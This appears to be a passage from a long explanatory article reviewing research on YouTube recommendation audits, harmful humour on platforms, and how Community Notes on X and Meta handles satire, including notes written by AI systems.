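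Early evidence gave the rabbit-hole theory some support. In 2020 Manoel Ribeiro and colleagues studied more than 330,000 videos and found that people who commented on milder "alt-lite" channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones. This shows that audiences moved, but they may have sought out the more extreme channels themselves. Ribeiro later helped run a test with bots that copied real users' viewing histories. Bots that then followed only YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than bots that kept following the real users, according to *The cultural ecology of social media*. Ribeiro wrote on X that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than usual (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

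These findings may partly reflect YouTube's own changes. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* cites evidence that around 2019 YouTube began to steer some traffic away from extreme content and towards mainstream media. An audit of the site today therefore can't show whether critics were wrong in 2018.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by building an imitation of YouTube, on which they could make recommendations more slanted than the real ones. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three, participants chose from four recommendations after each video. A slanted version offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other, while a balanced version offered two from each side. In the fourth,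 participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers, because the researchers assigned people to each version at random. But each person watched for only 15 to 30 minutes. The result does not rule out effects from years of viewing, or on a small number of vulnerable people. In *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even slight amplification can do damage on a site with so many users.

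Recent audits have examined YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short vertical videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) tracked recommendations starting from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. Relevance dropped immediately after the first recommendation as entertainment videos replaced those topics, and longer viewing made the drift more persistent. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) gave the number of videos classified as 685,842. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) compared still images from successive videos and again found that political topics drifted differently from general ones. Neither result suggests a rabbit hole, but recommending less political content also affects what people know about politics.

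*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), another recent audit, examines YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Bots opened a random video, let autoplay choose four more and recorded 20 recommendations at each stage. The researchers manually labelled the recommended videos by source type and political orientation, then modelled how recommendations changed along the sequence. The bots started with no viewing history, so the audit tests what YouTube offered newcomers, not people who already watched partisan channels.

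### Creators and the pressure to be seen

In *Mapping YouTube*, Rieder, Coromina and Matamoros-Fernández (2020) examined a sample of more than 36 million channels and described a steep hierarchy among creators. Channels with over 100,000 subscribers made up less than 1% of the total but accounted for most of those that did best in the "Up Next" study.

*Making a Living in the Creator Economy* (2023) examines the links in 137 million video descriptions from about 153,000 YouTube channels, a nearly complete set of those with at least 100,000 subscribers as of late 2019. Rieder, Borra, Coromina and Matamoros-Fernández found that creators relied increasingly on links to earn money and build an audience across several platforms, though this varied widely by channel size, subject and country. They argue that YouTube thrives on the economic pressure it puts on creators. The links are good evidence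 of what creators tried, but not of how much they earned.

In the 2024 article on bot-like behaviour, Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues examined how people shared YouTube videos on Twitter between February and May 2020, when platforms were relying more on automated moderation and writing new rules about acceptable conduct. They argue that such measures may affect emerging creators' attempts to get noticed. Treating the repetitive posting as defiance may overstate some YouTubers' political purpose, since a newcomer who posts the same link repeatedly may simply want more views.

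## Harmful humour and the limits of Community Notes

Matamoros-Fernández's TikTok research showed how racist jokes spread. In *Humour as an online safety issue*, she and her colleagues argue that platforms should assess such jokes as a safety risk, as they do false health information, even when the jokes break no law. The research drew on her Facebook grant.

Louisa Bartolo, Luke Troynar and Matamoros-Fernández define harmful humour as any humorous communication that targets a historically marginalised group or its members and undermines "their assurance as to equal status in the community". The definition covers sharing a joke as well as creating it, and doesn't require proof that the speaker meant harm or that a particular person felt hurt. They avoid the label "hate speech" because many people associate it with illegal speech.

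### How a lawful joke can harm

A single demeaning joke may do little damage, but people in marginalised groups hear similar jokes repeatedly, and the harm builds up. The article compares this to pollution, where environmental law already recognises that damage can accumulate and spread across society even when no one can trace it to a single act.

The larger claim is that these jokes lower a group's standing. John Stuart Mill thought speech harmful in only a few cases, such as incitement to violence. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests, and placed some racist jokes under a separate principle of offence. Jeremy Waldron, another legal scholar, objects that abuse of a marginalised group attacks its members' dignity, meaning their social standing, whether or not it upsets them. Matamoros-Fernández and her co-authors follow Waldron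 in their definition of harm.

They cite psychological research in which demeaning humour made people more tolerant of discrimination, but they did not measure harm themselves. They accept that it is very hard to prove a particular joke contributed to a social harm. Instead, they want platforms to judge the risk from the history behind a joke and who is joking about whom.

Some cases are easy to judge this way. The YouTuber Shane Dawson, who is white, performed blackface in old comedy videos and apologised in 2020. A harder case is the Australian cartoonist Mark Knight's 2018 drawing of Serena Williams, made after she argued with the umpire in the US Open final. The article describes the cartoon as punching up and down at once, because it criticised a famous athlete's behaviour but drew on racist caricature and the stereotype of the angry Black woman. The three co-authors count it as legal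 but harmful. Someone who gives more weight to press commentary could accept this description and still want platforms to take no action against the cartoon.

The approach is also difficult to apply in practice. The article claims that platforms can often verify the risk objectively from the context, including the speaker's position in society. That works for a well-known YouTuber, but moderators usually know little about an anonymous account, and recording users' race to judge their jokes would create a serious privacy problem. The co-authors concede that moderators could probably apply the approach only case by case.

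### The rules on four platforms

In August 2022 they searched the public rules of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok for 17 terms, including "joke", "satire", "mock" and "meme".

| Platform | Humour that the rules restricted | Humour that the rules protected |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Mocking victims of hate crimes or sexual exploitation; mocking a protected group over COVID-19 | Satire that mocks or criticises the offending material itself |
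| Twitter | Jokes that could confuse people about key election information | Parody accounts; memes and satire that cause no significant confusion about whether media are authentic |
| YouTube | Harassment with "I was joking" as the excuse | Insults in scripted satire, stand-up comedy and music; satire of misinformation |
| TikTok | Degrading statements that mock an individual | Satire in some circumstances; accounts that are clearly parodies |

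Facebook's rules were the most thorough. The article criticises all four companies for protecting satire and parody without properly defining them, and for not explaining how they treat ironic hate speech. This is a little harsh on Facebook, whose satire exception at least contained a test. The comparison covers only what the companies published, so it does not show how moderators applied the rules. It also dates quickly, since three of the four companies had changed their rules on humour in the year before the search.

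### Remedies and the free-speech objection

The phrase "legal but harmful" comes from the debate over Britain's Online Safety Bill. Early drafts would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks of lawful content that could harm adults and to explain how they would handle it. Civil liberties groups, including Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, warned that this would curtail lawful speech, particularly political dissent, and burden small companies. The government withdrew these duties and proposed instead that platforms give users more tools to avoid such material.

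Matamoros-Fernández and her co-authors reply that platforms already restrict plenty of lawful speech, often in response to a scandal, under rules that outsiders can't check. If the law doesn't cover this speech, the companies still decide what happens to it. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess risks and submit to audits but doesn't prescribe which jokes to allow. They also consider the mistaken removal of critical or harmless jokes a social harm in itself.

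They also reply that platforms can do much more than delete a post. Platforms can label it, put a warning screen in front of it, recommend it less or switch off likes and sharing. They can also publish material to teach users how jokes can harm.

This addresses the fear of mass deletion better than the fear of hidden control. A comedian can see that a video has gone, but may never learn that the platform has stopped recommending it. The co-authors acknowledge that such measures are hard to audit, which is a reason to support the platform observability that Rieder and Hofmann proposed. Tools that let users filter their own feeds avoid this problem, but the co-authors consider them inadequate. A harmful joke still reaches everyone else, and the people it targets have to filter it out themselves.

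In their 2023 essay, Bartolo and Matamoros-Fernández asked whether legal definitions of harm suit every online harm. Matamoros-Fernández's DECRA project applies this question to humour that harms women, though the QUT Digital Media Research Centre's project page lists no publications.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes adds context to posts without removing them. Twitter, now X, began it in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone under the post only if a bridging algorithm finds agreement that it is helpful among raters who usually disagree.

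The algorithm does this by trying to predict every rating. In simplified form, its model is:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The software estimates all these values from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the model attributes the pattern to the last term and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both groups like it, the model can't attribute their ratings to leaning, so the score rises. X's usual threshold for publication is 0.4. The model also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to succeed.

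Most Community Notes are never published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, found that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful" while 87.1% still needed more ratings. The share of notes that X publishes has broadly declined since May 2024.

### What volunteers do with satire

In *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, Jude and Matamoros-Fernández (2025) examined how Community Notes handles humour. The essay presents research they also published in the journal *New Media & Society*. They studied the system's design and closely read public notes whose writers had classified the post as satire. They do not give the number of notes in the essay, so it is better evidence of how volunteers reason than of how often they make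 a particular mistake.

Volunteers filling in the Community Notes form must first decide whether a post is misleading. This works better for false statistics than for satire, which misleads on purpose to make a point. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández found that volunteers resorted to sorting posts into true or false. The volunteers corrected jokes that criticised powerful people in much the same way as jokes that relied on racist or sexist stereotypes, without addressing the criticism or the stereotypes.

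Volunteers also rarely considered harm. The form used to include an optional question about whether a post could do "considerable harm" or "little harm", but X removed it in 2024. Even volunteers who answered it did not discuss the harm in their notes.

Meanwhile, some notes corrected harmless jokes. One post used an edited screenshot to claim that Elon Musk had changed the colour of the like button, a joke that people have repeated online for years. Users wrote four notes on the post, and one received enough helpful ratings for X to publish it. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández suspect that such notes pass easily because everyone can agree that the picture is fake and the joke isn't political.

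They could not test this suspicion by reading only published notes. A later comparison by the R Street Institute, a think tank, gives mixed results. *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X published 6.6% of the human-written notes about satire or jokes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. For AI-written notes, the figures were 25.9% and 18.0%. The human figures count against the idea that notes about jokes are published easily. However, the institute identified topics by searching for keywords in the notes, so its category mixes harmless pranks with divisive satire.

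Some volunteers also object to correcting jokes. In Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), a volunteer used a note to tell the others that jokes do not need notes.

Volunteers can use humour themselves. Kasianenko, Matamoros-Fernández and Boichak (2025), in *Community-Led Moderation in ‘the Ruins’ of Twitter/X*, studied the North Atlantic Fella Organization, an online group that counters Russian propaganda about Ukraine. They interviewed 24 members and examined 189 notes that mentioned the group. Members encouraged one another to join Community Notes, and sometimes used notes to ridicule pro-Russian accounts. The researchers concluded that volunteers can fill gaps left by a platform, though the work takes a lot of time and emotional effort. These findings are more favourable to volunteer moderation than those of the satire study, but these volunteers shared a cause and supported each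 other, which people who rate notes on their own may not do.

### Evidence from larger studies

The best support for the criticism of consensus comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, along with data on political divisions in 13 countries. As intended, the algorithm identified the main political divide in each country and selected notes with support from both sides, so it moderates polarising posts less. Notes related to recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany fared systematically worse than other notes. The study did not examine humour, but a racist joke about immigration is likely to divide raters in the same way.

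The riots that followed a fatal stabbing in Southport, England, in 2024 show what this can mean for a minority. False rumours about the attacker helped fuel the riots. According to Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, the think tank Demos found that only 4.6% of the posts it studied had a visible Community Note during the riots. Delay was part of the problem, since notes took an average of 7.8 hours to appear. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median delay of more than 15 hours for misleading posts in its own research, although most viewing and sharing happens in the first few hours.

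Whether a claim receives a note depends on how hard it is to check as well as on politics. An obviously edited screenshot is easy to check, but other false claims are plausible and hard to check. Only 4.6% of claims in this harder group receive a note, according to a September 2026 conference report on the research blog snurb.info. One explanation is that a difficult note takes more work and earns no greater reward.

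The notes that X does publish perform well. Medical professionals rated 97% of a sample of COVID-19 notes as accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes for X, but outside researchers produced these figures. In a survey experiment by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues, Americans on both sides of politics trusted notes more than generic warnings, mainly because notes explained what was wrong.

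These results are serious evidence that the system is useful, but they do not settle the complaint about humour. A note can be accurate, trusted and effective while ignoring the stereotype in a joke. The algorithm gives volunteers a reason to ignore it, because a note that calls a joke racist invites more disagreement than one that says the picture is fake.

In their Tech Policy Press essay, Jude and Matamoros-Fernández expected Meta's version to favour the political right, which looks weaker than their other claims. On X, volunteers flagged twice as many misleading posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and bias among raters did not explain the difference, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. Meta's system could still turn out differently, especially since the company relaxed its hate speech rules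 at the same time.

### Notes written by AI

X has allowed AI systems to write notes since September 2025, though only people can rate them. Miller and colleagues report that X's own system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of published notes by June 2026. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. The difference was similar among raters on the left but only about one point among those on the right. Raters also thought the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources.

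Even so, X published 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing, because their system had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. The R Street Institute instead found that X published AI notes twice as often as human ones, but it compared notes on different posts. Part of that gap may come from AI writers choosing posts on which people were likely to agree.

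AI has therefore increased the number of notes without changing what counts as a good one. X requires new AI writers to pass an automated check that predicts whether a note addresses a post's claims without adding opinion. The Community Writer also uses a model to pick the posts most likely to get a published note. Both steps favour the narrow factual correction that Jude and Matamoros-Fernández criticise. An AI writer can submit notes only on posts it has classified as misleading. In R Street Institute's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

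### Meta's version and the Oversight Board

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes. By September, volunteers had written 15,000 notes and Meta had published 900 of them, or 6%. At the end of that year, outsiders could not examine how Meta chose which notes to publish. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025) pointed out that Meta, unlike X, had released neither its algorithm nor its ratings.

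The board was collecting comments because Meta had asked it which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes abroad. Full Fact's submission cites the Tech Policy Press essay's criticisms that the system doesn't ask whether a post is harmful, that it relies on judging posts true or false, and that consensus is of doubtful value. The charity asked Meta to adopt a framework for judging harm and to keep professional fact-checkers. It has an obvious interest in keeping fact-checkers, but that does not affect its request for a harm framework.

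In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board seriously doubted whether notes could meaningfully address misinformation linked to harm, because they appear slowly and in small numbers. It also warned that an algorithm built around a single political divide could overlook divisions of ethnicity, religion, language or caste. Majority groups that disagree about politics might then agree on a misleading note about a minority. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández worried about harm that notes ignore, and the board adds to their case by describing harm that notes could cause. But the board did not evaluate how well the system had worked in the United States, and it thought notes could improve online discussion if they were fast, plentiful and hard to manipulate.

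### Her views on automated moderation

Matamoros-Fernández has expressed caution about using AI in moderation without opposing it. In the 2023 article, she and her co-authors doubted that automated removal should be the only or main answer to online harm. They wanted platforms to audit whether their software, including its handling of humour, wrongly flags or fails to protect the people who suffer most from abuse.

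In the 2025 essay, she and Jude recommended moderation by "a combination of experts, AI, and crowd workers situated in place and time". Such workers know the local context, which moderators often need to understand a joke. According to RMIT's *The Repost #05* (2025), Jude later proposed that journalists, fact-checkers and professional moderators help choose which posts Community Notes should check, taking potential harm into account. X could try this without changing its algorithm, since volunteers would still write and rate the notes.
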